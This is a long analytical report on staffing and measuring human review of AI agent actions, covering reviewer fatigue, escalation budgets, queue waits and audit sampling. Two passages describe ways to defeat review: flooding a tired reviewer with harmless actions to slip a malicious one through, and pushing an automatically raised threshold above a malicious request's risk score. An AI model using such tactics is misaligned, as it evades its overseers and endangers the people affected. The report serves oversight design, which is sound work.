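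Clinicians have standard formats for passing on information about a patient. SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The table applies I-PASS to an invented request about old branches.

| Part | In a hospital | In the agent's request |
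|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | This would permanently delete shared work |
| Patient summary | History and current condition | You asked to "clean up old branches"; 14 match, and other people created 5 of them |
| Action list | What the next team has to do | Choose the server, your own machine or neither |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | Three branches contain work found nowhere else; archiving would keep it |
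| Synthesis by the receiver | The receiver repeats the main points | You type which copies to delete |

The last part may be the most useful for agents, because a user has to at least consider the question to name the right copies, whereas they can click "approve" without reading anything. Naming the copies takes longer, though, so an operator should save this kind of question for serious actions.

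Even if these formats work in hospitals, they may not help reviewers catch bad actions. A handover prepares a colleague to take over a patient's care, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether the sender is wrong. An agent that has misunderstood its task will repeat the misunderstanding in the form. Where possible, the software, rather than the agent, should supply facts such as who created each branch and whether a backup exists.

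Another problem with SBAR is that its final part asks the sender for a recommendation, which is what swayed the analysts in the trial.

### Leaving out the recommendation

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the person's own assessment first. Turner suggests telling an agent in its standing instructions to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial didn't test these remedies. Every analyst's agent favoured one side, so the result shows how strong a recommendation's influence can be, but not how much a neutral list of options would reduce it. An agent might still reveal its preference through the order of options or the care it takes over each argument.

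Leaving out the recommendation can also discard useful information. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails users have reported as possible fraud. Compared with a control group, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many fraudulent emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent's explanations of its verdicts and the order in which it presented the emails both contributed to the gain. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the result is plausible because advice from an accurate agent should help.

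Whether an email is fraudulent is a matter of fact, so following a good adviser makes the analyst right more often. But there was no correct way to weight the farms, so following the agent only replaced the analyst's preferences with the agent's. An operator could let agents recommend answers to factual questions and have them list the options without a recommendation when the choice depends on what the user wants. For the branches, the agent should say which ones contain unique work without nudging the user towards deleting them.

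### Recording the reviewer's view first

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. The operator can then compare the reviewer's first view, the agent's recommendation and the final decision.

The analyst trial suggests that this helps only partly. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they still switched in 60% of cases, compared with the 86% of all decisions that followed the agent. The analysts with an early opinion may also have been the most confident, and so would have resisted more anyway. But they hadn't formally recorded their views, and doing so might have made them more reluctant to switch.

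Recording reviewers' first views shows when they change their minds, even if it doesn't stop them from doing so. If reviewers nearly always move to the agent's position, an operator can look at a sample of those cases and judge whether the agent offered new facts or only a confident argument. Without a record of the first views, the operator couldn't tell reviewers who already agreed with the agent from those who deferred to it.

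Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. Writing down an opinion before every command would be too tedious, but doing so is more realistic for a few decisions a week, such as a large payment or the design of an analysis.

They also advise against choosing a reviewer who benefits from approval. This advice is hard to follow with personal agents, because the user who wants the task finished is usually also the only person who knows what they meant. For actions that affect others, the operator could ask the user what they intended and ask a colleague about the risk.

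### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A reviewer also needs to understand the work, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes this understanding. People who delegate a task practise it less, gather less evidence for themselves and lose track of what the system is doing. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. Newcomers may be worse off than experts because they may never learn the task.

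Training could make this worse. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a model has done well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these will make careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

Their evidence for lost skills is suggestive. It includes developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people who have used agents for a year catch fewer dangerous actions than they did at the start.

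One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt with experience. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also gave the agent full automatic approval more often, in over 40% of sessions for those with 750 sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

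This weakens the claim that experience makes users passive, but it doesn't refute the argument about skills. An agent that runs without approvals can do more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. People who found the agent frustrating may have left before becoming experienced users. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has nothing to do with oversight. The data also cover only users who had signed up within the previous five months, too short a period to show whether a programmer's knowledge fades over years.

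*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people might exchange some technical skills for better judgement, but warns that this exchange would hide a risk. People who always delegate the same narrow task first may lose that one skill while staying competent at everything else, and the paper identifies no sure way to prevent this.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some work without AI, and that teams rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. Unassisted work is slower, so an operator should focus it on the skills that reviewers need when an agent fails. For example, if agents manage a team's branches, each reviewer could recover a deleted branch by hand a few times a year.

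## Working out how many escalations a team can absorb

As escalations increase, reviewers run out of hours, agents wait too long for answers, and reviewers stop reading carefully. Each problem limits how many escalations reviewers can judge properly per hour or day, and the lowest of these limits is the escalation budget. The threshold formula doesn't produce this number because it applies to one decision at a time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, concludes that an operator can't choose its escalation rules separately from its staffing.

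### Reviewer hours

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, nearly all of them safe, and a person needs four minutes to judge each escalated action. The review workload then depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Needless escalations a day | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 850 | 56.7 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 2.7 |

Anthropic measured these rates for Claude Code's fast filter alone and for the filter followed by reasoning. Claude Code sends most blocked actions back to the agent, so the hours apply to a team that sends every flagged action to a person. If ten of the 10,000 actions were dangerous and the check flagged all ten, judging them would add only 40 minutes. Jarmak (2026) also warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a low false-alarm rate can still overwhelm reviewers when most actions are benign.

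Faster reviews don't necessarily save time. *Queue & AI* counts both the time people spend reviewing and the time they later spend fixing missed errors. The backlog stays under control only if this total is below the hours available. Suppose reviewers cut each review from four minutes to two, and a missed error takes 30 minutes to fix. If the shorter reviews miss one more error in every 15 requests, fixing it takes up the 30 minutes saved.

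### Waiting time

A reviewer who has enough hours in total can still keep agents waiting, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. At four minutes each, one reviewer can answer up to 15 requests an hour. The standard model of a single queue gives the mean wait before a review starts as

λ / (μ(μ − λ)),

where λ is the number of requests arriving per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can answer per hour.

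| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait | Average number of requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 5 minutes | 0.6 |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 3 |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 13 |
| 15 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 12 to 14 requests an hour adds a sixth to the work but makes the wait three and a half times as long, because a busy reviewer has little spare time to clear the backlog that builds up when several requests arrive together.

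The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four minutes, and that one reviewer answers requests in order without a break. If every review took exactly four minutes, the waits would halve to 8 and 28 minutes. The figures are long-run averages, and at 14 requests an hour the queue takes days to settle. A reviewer who started each morning with an empty queue would see shorter waits than 56 minutes. But if many agents hit the same problem at once, the waits could be much longer.

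Some requests also wait much longer than the average. At 12 requests an hour, about 18% wait more than half an hour. To start 95% of reviews within five minutes, a lone reviewer could take only about two requests an hour.

### What the agent does while it waits

If each agent stops completely after asking, 14 requests an hour will leave an average of 13 agents idle in the queue. An agent that moves on to unrelated work wastes less time, but it may ask more questions and lengthen the queue. The facts can also change before the answer arrives. A colleague might add work to an old branch while the request to delete it is waiting, so the software should check the branch again after the user approves.

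Some systems let an action go ahead unless a person stops it in time. *SARC* compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the period in which someone can still easily undo the action. For example, if a mail system holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, and one reviewer receives 12 requests an hour, about half the messages would leave before the reviewer looked at them. *SARC* requires the system to treat an action as denied if nobody can review it within that period.

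Denial is a sensible default when an agent asks to delete a branch, because the deletion can wait, but a poor one when delay is dangerous. Makers of driverless cars also have to choose a default. Several told Senator Edward J. Markey's office, for its *Remote Back Seat Operators* investigation, that their cars are often designed to pull off the road if they can't reach a remote operator in time. That is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but the car has to do it without help.

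### When more oversight makes a system less safe

The third limit is how many requests people can review before their judgement declines. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Turan used the 125 agent actions from the risk-scoring test to simulate how such a decline would affect an escalation policy.

In the simulation, a reviewer judges the first 10, 25 or 50 requests perfectly. The chance of catching a dangerous action then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. Raising the escalation rate therefore reduces the number of dangerous actions that nobody reviews, but increases the number that a tired reviewer approves.

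| Requests judged perfectly | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if every action is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse at all three capacities. As Turan states, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the simulated reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be best. The study provides no evidence that people tire as the curve assumes.

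An operator shouldn't copy the 64% to 72% either. Even the lower rate means 80 requests, far more than the reviewer can judge well. It scores best in the test because most of the actions there are dangerous and even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of them. In ordinary work, where dangerous actions are rare, most of those 80 requests would be false alarms that tire the reviewer. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and never recovers by taking a break.

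Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. The reviewer could judge 25 requests perfectly. The attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions. Under a policy that escalated 26%, it never succeeded until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time under either policy. A lower escalation rate forces the attacker to send more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

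Some evidence points to a similar decline in real reviewers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall, the share of true cases they caught, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. It also cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. The single misdiagnosis is weak evidence, but the fall in recall is large enough to matter when planning a reviewer's day.

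### From three limits to one budget

The table works out a budget for one reviewer who spends six hours a day on requests that take four minutes each.

| Limit | How the operator gets it | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 6 hours at 15 an hour | 90 |
| Waiting time | 6 hours at the rate that gives a mean wait of five minutes (8.3 an hour) | 50 |
| Judgement | Assumed cutoff, below the point where testers did badly | 30 |

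The budget is 30, the smallest of the three figures. That figure is also the least certain, because the experiment doesn't show where the decline begins. Its testers answered prompts during a coding task, which may tire people differently from four-minute reviews. An operator should treat a figure like this as provisional and replace it with results from its own reviewers.

The choice of limit greatly affects staffing. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, ten reviewers would seem enough for the 10,000 daily actions based on hours alone, but the company would need at least 29 if each reviewer were limited to 30 requests a day. With the same 30-request limit and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would need two.

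To turn the budget into a threshold, the operator can take a typical day's log, set aside the cases that mandatory triggers would escalate, and rank the rest by risk score. If the budget is 30 escalations a day and the triggers use 10, the twentieth-highest score is the lowest threshold that stays within the budget. The operator should then compare it with the threshold from the cost formula. If the cost formula would escalate 60 cases instead of 20, the team lacks the reviewers for 40 cases a day, and the operator has to decide openly what happens to those cases.

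If a team caps its reviewers' workload, the cases over the cap still need decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a capacity cap for institutions that review AI output, proves that the cap limits the reviewers' work but not the length of the queue. If 60 requests arrive each day and the team answers 30, the backlog grows by 30 a day, and after two weeks a new request waits about 14 days.

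### Software that respects the limits

Researchers have designed methods that choose which cases to send to people who have limited time or get tired. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents one called DeCCaF. One model estimates whether a case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a batch of cases at once, because sending each case to the best analyst would overload that person.

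Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, tracks how many cases a person has already judged. It assumes that people improve slightly as they warm up and then get worse. The system learns through reinforcement learning to save the person's attention for cases where it will help most, because every case it sends makes later judgements less reliable.

| | DeCCaF | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Past cases with the right answer, the cost of an error and one analyst's decision; the number of cases each analyst can take | The current case; the number the person has already judged |
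| Objective | The lowest cost of errors across a batch, within each analyst's limit | The highest accuracy over a session, with the person's workload kept within a set range |
| Test | Applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated analysts | Four sets of images, with simulated people |
| Reported gain | Cost of errors 8.4% lower on average | Accuracy score 0.9 to 3.0 points above the best alternative |

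DeCCaF beat the main alternative in five of six scenarios and did no better than assigning cases at random in the sixth. FALCON's advantage depended on how quickly people tired. On one set of images, it was 0.8 points when people stayed accurate throughout, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue.

All the human decisions in both experiments were simulated. Zhang and colleagues also tried the fatigue curve from the mammogram study, and FALCON still outperformed the alternatives, but no radiologist worked with the system. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring, although a long deployment script probably tires a reviewer more than a request to install a package.

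An operator can't use either method to work out how large the budget should be. The DeCCaF experiment gave each of the nine analysts and the software roughly a tenth of the cases, so it tested only who should get which case. Working in batches also suits fraud alerts that can wait until the afternoon better than it suits agents that have stopped mid-task.

In these experiments, the software decides the cases that aren't sent to people, and on some images it is more accurate than a tired person. For an agent, however, the equivalent may be to let a doubtful action run without review. When a reviewer is tired and the action is dangerous, the operator should find another reviewer or hold the action.

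Alves and colleagues also warn that their method could give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record would then look worse than it should. They suggest assigning every analyst some cases at random for a fair comparison.

### A blackout in San Francisco

Waymo's driverless taxis show how quickly requests can overwhelm a remote team. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The assistants respond only to requests and don't watch the cars continuously.

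On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for human help rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

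The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic as well as those delayed by the backlog. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the confirmation rule caused serious trouble even though the cars handled most junctions successfully.

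The simple queue model assumes that one request doesn't make another more likely. In the blackout, a single event led many cars to send the same request. A company's agents could do the same if a shared login service failed. The backlog also made itself worse. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first.

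The staffing figures come to about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, but this ratio doesn't measure how busy the assistants are. An assistant would have 84 seconds for each answer if every vehicle sent one question an hour, and 14 minutes if every vehicle sent one every ten hours. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote operators intervene, and all seven refused to say.

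Fast answers can also be wrong. The same investigation cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### When demand exceeds the budget

Reviewing the most serious requests first, as in medical triage, is a useful start. Suppose 2 of the 14 requests an hour come from red triggers. If the reviewer always takes those next, their mean wait falls from 56 minutes to about 4, while the other twelve wait about 65 minutes. This works only if few requests get priority. *Flow-by-Flow* similarly notes that a second queue forms if too many people use its route for submissions that exceed the cap.

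Batching reduces the number of decisions. A user who answers one question about 14 branches might need ten minutes instead of 56 for 14 separate reviews. Waymo improved on this after the blackout. It can now mark a whole region as having no power, so every car there has that context and sends fewer requests. But a batch should contain only similar cases, because people are more likely to approve everything together when the list is long and mixed. The first request in a batch also has to wait for the rest.

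Narrower permissions prevent some escalations. If agents can't delete anything on shared servers, nobody has to review requests to do so. An agent can instead list the branches that look unused, and a person can remove them once a month. The company loses some automation this way, so narrower permissions make most sense for actions that trigger many reviews and save little work when automated.

At 14 requests an hour, a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the mean wait from 56 minutes to about one minute. Each person also judges half as many requests, which helps with fatigue. But colleagues can share only the questions that don't depend on what the user meant. New reviewers also need time to train, and Waymo had less than an hour for that.

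Slowing the agents works immediately. Running them about a seventh slower reduces requests from 14 an hour to 12 and cuts the mean wait by 40 minutes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a capacity budget for each reviewer, and suggests adding delays, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers when demand exceeds it. Agents also shouldn't keep repeating unanswered requests. Jarmak describes how unlimited retries in computing systems add to the load just when capacity has fallen.

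If none of this is enough, the operator can refuse some of the work, as Waymo did when it stopped taking passengers. Refusing a task at the start is better than abandoning it partway, when the agent may already have changed half the files. Refusal may become routine if agents multiply faster than reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that if demand grows at a constant rate and the team stays the same size, the share of requests the team can accept shrinks at that rate, so the share halves each year if demand doubles.

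### Why quietly raising the threshold is the worst choice

An operator can also clear the queue by raising the escalation threshold. Suppose it raises the threshold from a 5% chance of error to 10%, and 100 actions a day fall between the two. If those actions have an average error chance of 7%, about seven wrong actions a day will now run without review. Waits get shorter, reviewers are less tired, and the operator's usual figures all improve, but nobody sees the additional errors until they cause damage.

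People notice the effects of the other responses. Users complain about slow agents, managers see the wages of extra reviewers, and refused work stays undone. This puts pressure on the operator to fix the shortage. Quietly changing the threshold removes that pressure and shifts the harm to whoever suffers from the errors, such as the colleague whose branch disappears. The change is also easy to leave in place after the rush has ended, just as some British ambulance services kept the triage thresholds they had changed during the pandemic.

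If the software automatically raises the threshold whenever the queue is long, an attacker can send enough harmless requests to lift the threshold above the risk score of a malicious one. The malicious request then skips review, so the attacker doesn't have to tire the reviewer.

Raising the threshold can be reasonable when reviewers are busy, because the cost of asking rises. If that cost doubles while the cost of an error stays the same, the formula raises the threshold from 5% to 10%. An operator who makes this change openly can state how many extra errors it expects, exempt the mandatory triggers and set a date for restoring the old threshold.

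Waymo's response to the blackout was closer to this. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now changing them to match its larger fleet. It also gave the cars better information about power cuts, so they had less need to request confirmation. But its explanation doesn't include how often assistants had told a car not to go, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the checks provided.

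## Measuring missed and needless escalations

An operator has to count both missed and needless escalations to know how much protection its checks provide. Both counts depend on the reference standard, the later test that determines whether a case needed a human.

### Two standards in trauma care

The most common standard in trauma research is an Injury Severity Score above 15. The score measures how badly a patient was hurt, which isn't quite the same as whether they needed the trauma team. A single stab wound can have a low score and still require immediate surgery.

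A later standard, the Need for Trauma Intervention, looks at what happened to the patient in hospital. *Evaluating age-based vital sign cutoffs for pediatric trauma*, a study of Japanese data, lists its six criteria. A patient meets the standard if any one of them applies:

- death in hospital within 60 hours
- a transfusion of red blood cells within 4 hours of arrival
- three or more days in intensive care
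- mechanical ventilation within 3 days
- surgery within 90 minutes
- a procedure guided by imaging, such as blocking a bleeding vessel, within 90 minutes

Researchers combine the two standards in different ways. The Japanese study counts a child as a major trauma patient only if both apply. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* accepts either one and allows 24 hours instead of 90 minutes for the imaging procedure. According to *On Scene Injury Severity Prediction (OSISP) model for trauma*, changes in how hospitals code injuries have led to recommendations to lower the injury score cutoff from 15 to 12.

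Holmberg and colleagues' Swedish study of 29 triage criteria shows how much the choice of standard matters. They used a newer version of the injury score, but also recorded which patients needed an emergency intervention, such as surgery or a chest drain, within 24 hours. Of the 102 patients counted as over-triaged, 21 (21%) needed one, compared with only 5 of the 47 counted as under-triaged. The table compares the two standards for the same 626 patients.

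| | Injury score above 15 | Emergency intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed the full team | 163 | 95 |
| Miss rate | 28.8% | about 16% |
| Share of full alerts that were needless | 49.8% | about 61% |

The figures in the last column are approximate because the published counts don't add up exactly. Judged by the second standard, the same criteria look better at avoiding misses and worse at avoiding needless alerts.

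The second standard also has a weakness, because doctors decide who gets an intervention. A full trauma team may operate more readily than a lone surgeon would, and each operation makes the alert look justified.

A registry that selects cases by one standard may also leave out cases that another standard would count as missed. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* uses a registry that includes patients without an alert only if they had an injury score above 9, a penetrating injury or a serious isolated head injury. A patient with a lower score who needed urgent surgery for another reason, and got no alert, would not appear in it. An AI agent's operator should therefore log every action the agent takes, with its context, including actions that looked harmless at the time.

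### Three standards for agents

An operator could label an agent's actions by whether harm followed, by what a panel of reviewers later decides, or by whether the user would have objected. The table applies each standard to an agent that deleted shared branches after a user asked it to "clean up old branches".

| Standard | Did the deletion need a human? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | Only if someone later needs a deleted branch | Depends on luck, and the harm may take months to appear |
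| A panel's later verdict | Probably yes, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible | Reviewers disagree |
| The user's objection | Yes, if they meant only their own machine | The user may not know or care about the risk to others |

Realised harm is the hardest standard to dispute, but it can't show whether an escalation was needed. If a person stops an action, no harm follows, whether or not the action was dangerous.

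Labelling an action by the user's wishes can give a different result from labelling it by the harm it caused. In their tests of permission checkers, Yang and colleagues counted an action as exceeding permission if it targeted something outside the permitted set. Three such actions would have been fine if judged by harm, because they changed nothing: one was a dry run, and two tried to restart services that didn't exist.

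OpenAI's test of its automated reviewer shows that labels depend on judgments of seriousness. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer missed 0.7% of synthetic attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included attacks that deleted or altered data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. The reviewer let most of the extra cases through because it judged them not serious enough. The researchers often agreed, so many of these misses may be errors in the labels.

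OpenAI measured needless denials on requests that users had approved, so any approvals given by reflex could make correct denials count as errors.

A panel's verdict is probably the best main standard, because it can apply to both escalated and unescalated actions. The panel should know what the user says they meant, and should judge the action on what the agent could have known beforehand. The operator can record any actual harm separately. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions used a scale that could serve here, with 0 for a reversible local change (such as overwriting a scratch file), 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm across a whole company.

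### How far reviewers agree

Panels often disagree about what needs a human. In Turan's test, a language model playing three reviewers labelled each of the 125 risky actions as safe, in need of approval, or blocked. Agreement between the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Since the reviewers weren't people, this figure doesn't show how much people would disagree.

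It does show that the labels are contestable. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 actions safe, leaving 30% that needed a human, while the "cautious" reviewer rated only 45 safe, leaving 64%. An agent that escalated exactly the 38 actions the pragmatic reviewer did not rate safe would have a miss rate of zero by that reviewer's labels and more than 50% by the cautious reviewer's.

Four other studies used human judgments. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer science students whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in each of 156 scenarios. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three trained annotators mark the points in a coding agent's 56-action run at which someone should have interrupted it. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people judged whether each of a set of agent actions was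 safe. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts used written definitions to label what agents did on a phone.

| Question | Raters | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| When should someone interrupt? (Modgil) | 3 people | 0.05 |
| Act, ask permission, ask for a fact, or refuse? (Pochampally) | 3 people | 0.44 |
| Safe, needs approval or blocked? (Turan) | 3 model roles | 0.52 |
| Act, or do anything else? (Pochampally) | 3 people | 0.54 |
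| Was the output safe? (*Safe, or Simply Incapable?*) | 2 people | about 0.75 |
| Was the action safe? (*AURA-Eval*) | 3 people | 0.76 |

The studies use slightly different statistics and very different cases, so only large gaps in the table mean much. People seem to agree fairly well on whether a given action is safe, less well on whether the agent should have asked, and hardly at all on the exact moment to step in. Modgil's three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions, and they never all marked the same one. That result comes from a single run, but it suggests that an operator should count an escalation as correct if it comes at any point before the harmful action, rather than require it at one particular step.

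*AURA-Eval* excluded scenarios that turned out to be ambiguous, which partly explains its high score. Operators should keep such scenarios in their own tests, because when careful people can't agree on what the user authorised, that is usually a reason for the agent to ask.

Disagreement between annotators affects comparisons less than absolute rates. In Pochampally's study, changing the annotator moved one model's score by as much as 25 points, but the ranking of the ten models stayed much the same. An operator who keeps the same panel and instructions can therefore be fairly confident that one threshold misses fewer escalations than another, even if the true miss rate is uncertain. Reporting the miss rate based on the strictest panel member's judgments alongside the rate based on the most lenient member's would show how uncertain it is.

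### What rare harm does to the rates

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a check sends every action it flags to a person. If the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and flags 0.4% of safe ones, the rates Anthropic measured for its automated reviewer, it flags on average 8.3 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. About 83% of the escalations are therefore needless, while about 0.02% of the unescalated actions are dangerous.

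The next table keeps the same check and changes only the base rate.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Share of escalations that are needless | Share of unescalated actions that are misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 32% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 4% | 1.9% |
| 35% | 1% | 8.4% |

Under the American College of Surgeons' old limits of 35% and 5% for these two columns, the check would exceed the 35% limit in the top row, meet both limits in the middle rows, and exceed the 5% limit in the bottom row, even though it distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones equally well in all four. Neither limit is meaningful for an agent unless the operator also states the denominator and the base rate.

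In the Korean study of injured children, the error rates depend heavily on the denominator. Choi and colleagues used the miss rate and the false-alarm rate because critics say the usual trauma calculation understates under-triage when most injuries are minor. By the false-alarm rate, their recommended cutoffs kept over-triage within the 35% limit. But about 99.8% of the flagged children survived, so over-triage was nearly 100% as a share of alerts. The cutoffs missed about 9% of the children who died, but these were only about one in 10,000 of the children who weren't flagged.

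Companies' figures for agents need the same care. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it examined. Trębacz and colleagues also present this as 99.93% of all actions, which includes the majority that never left the sandbox and so weren't reviewed. Block rates per action can also be much lower than the share of sessions in which users encounter a block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one block. A check that blocks 0.4% of actions would produce that result if a session had about 26 actions.

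### Why misses stay hidden

Someone annoyed by a needless escalation can complain, but a missed escalation looks the same in the log as an action the agent was right to take alone, and usually nobody reviews it.

Even users who are present when an AI fails often don't report it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations and found a failure in about 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Only 12% of the failures were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

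These were conversations from 2023 and 2024, not agents at work, and a model assigned the labels. Many users also sent only one message, which gave them little chance to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Newer models failed far less often when they answered 2,000 of the same opening messages, but most of their failures were still invisible. An operator who relies on complaints will probably undercount misses by a wide margin and hear mainly about needless questions.

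### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to find misses is to have people judge a random sample of unescalated actions. If a share *s* of these actions are misses, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With *s* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, that chance is 5%. An operator who finds no misses in 3,000 actions can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%. The same formula gives the 3/*n* limit used earlier for retiring triggers.

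The sample has to be larger if it contains misses.

| Misses found | Sample needed to put the share below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The operator should fix the sample size in advance. Adding cases until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

A sample with no errors is also evidence only about the kind of work it came from. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false alarms in 10,000 test cases, which puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 0.038% by a slightly stricter formula. But the cases came from templates, and according to the paper, they can't show how the system would handle content it wasn't tuned for.

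More importantly, 0.1% isn't a demanding target when danger is rare. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, an agent that never escalates anything has a miss share of 0.1%. If an operator's check catches 8 dangerous actions per 10,000 and an audit of 3,000 other cases finds no dangerous actions, the operator knows only that the check probably misses fewer than 10 per 10,000. The miss rate could therefore still be more than 50%.

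To show that the miss rate is below 20%, the operator would need to rule out more than 2 misses per 10,000 cases, which takes a sample of 15,000 cases with no misses. Reviewing them at four minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If the true miss rate were 17%, even that sample wouldn't be enough, because it would probably contain two or three misses.

Auditors also overlook some misses, which increases the number of apparently clean cases the operator needs. If auditors recognise 80% of misses, that number rises from 3,000 to 3,750. If they do no better than the testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, it rises to about 22,000. Auditors should therefore have more time and information than reviewers do, and they shouldn't know how the agent or the automated reviewer rated an action.

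### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

An operator can find more misses for the same auditing effort by sampling more heavily from actions that almost triggered an escalation. It then has to weight the results, because these actions are overrepresented in the sample. In the example below, an agent takes 200,000 unescalated actions in a month, and auditors check 2,000 of them.

| | Just below the threshold | All other actions |
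|---|---|---|
| Unescalated actions | 4,000 | 196,000 |
| Audited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses found | 10 | 1 |
| Actions each audited case represents | 4 | 196 |
| Estimated misses | 40 | 196 |

The estimated total is 236 misses, or 0.12% of the unescalated actions. Dividing the 11 misses by the 2,000 audited cases without weighting would give 0.55%, more than four times the weighted estimate.

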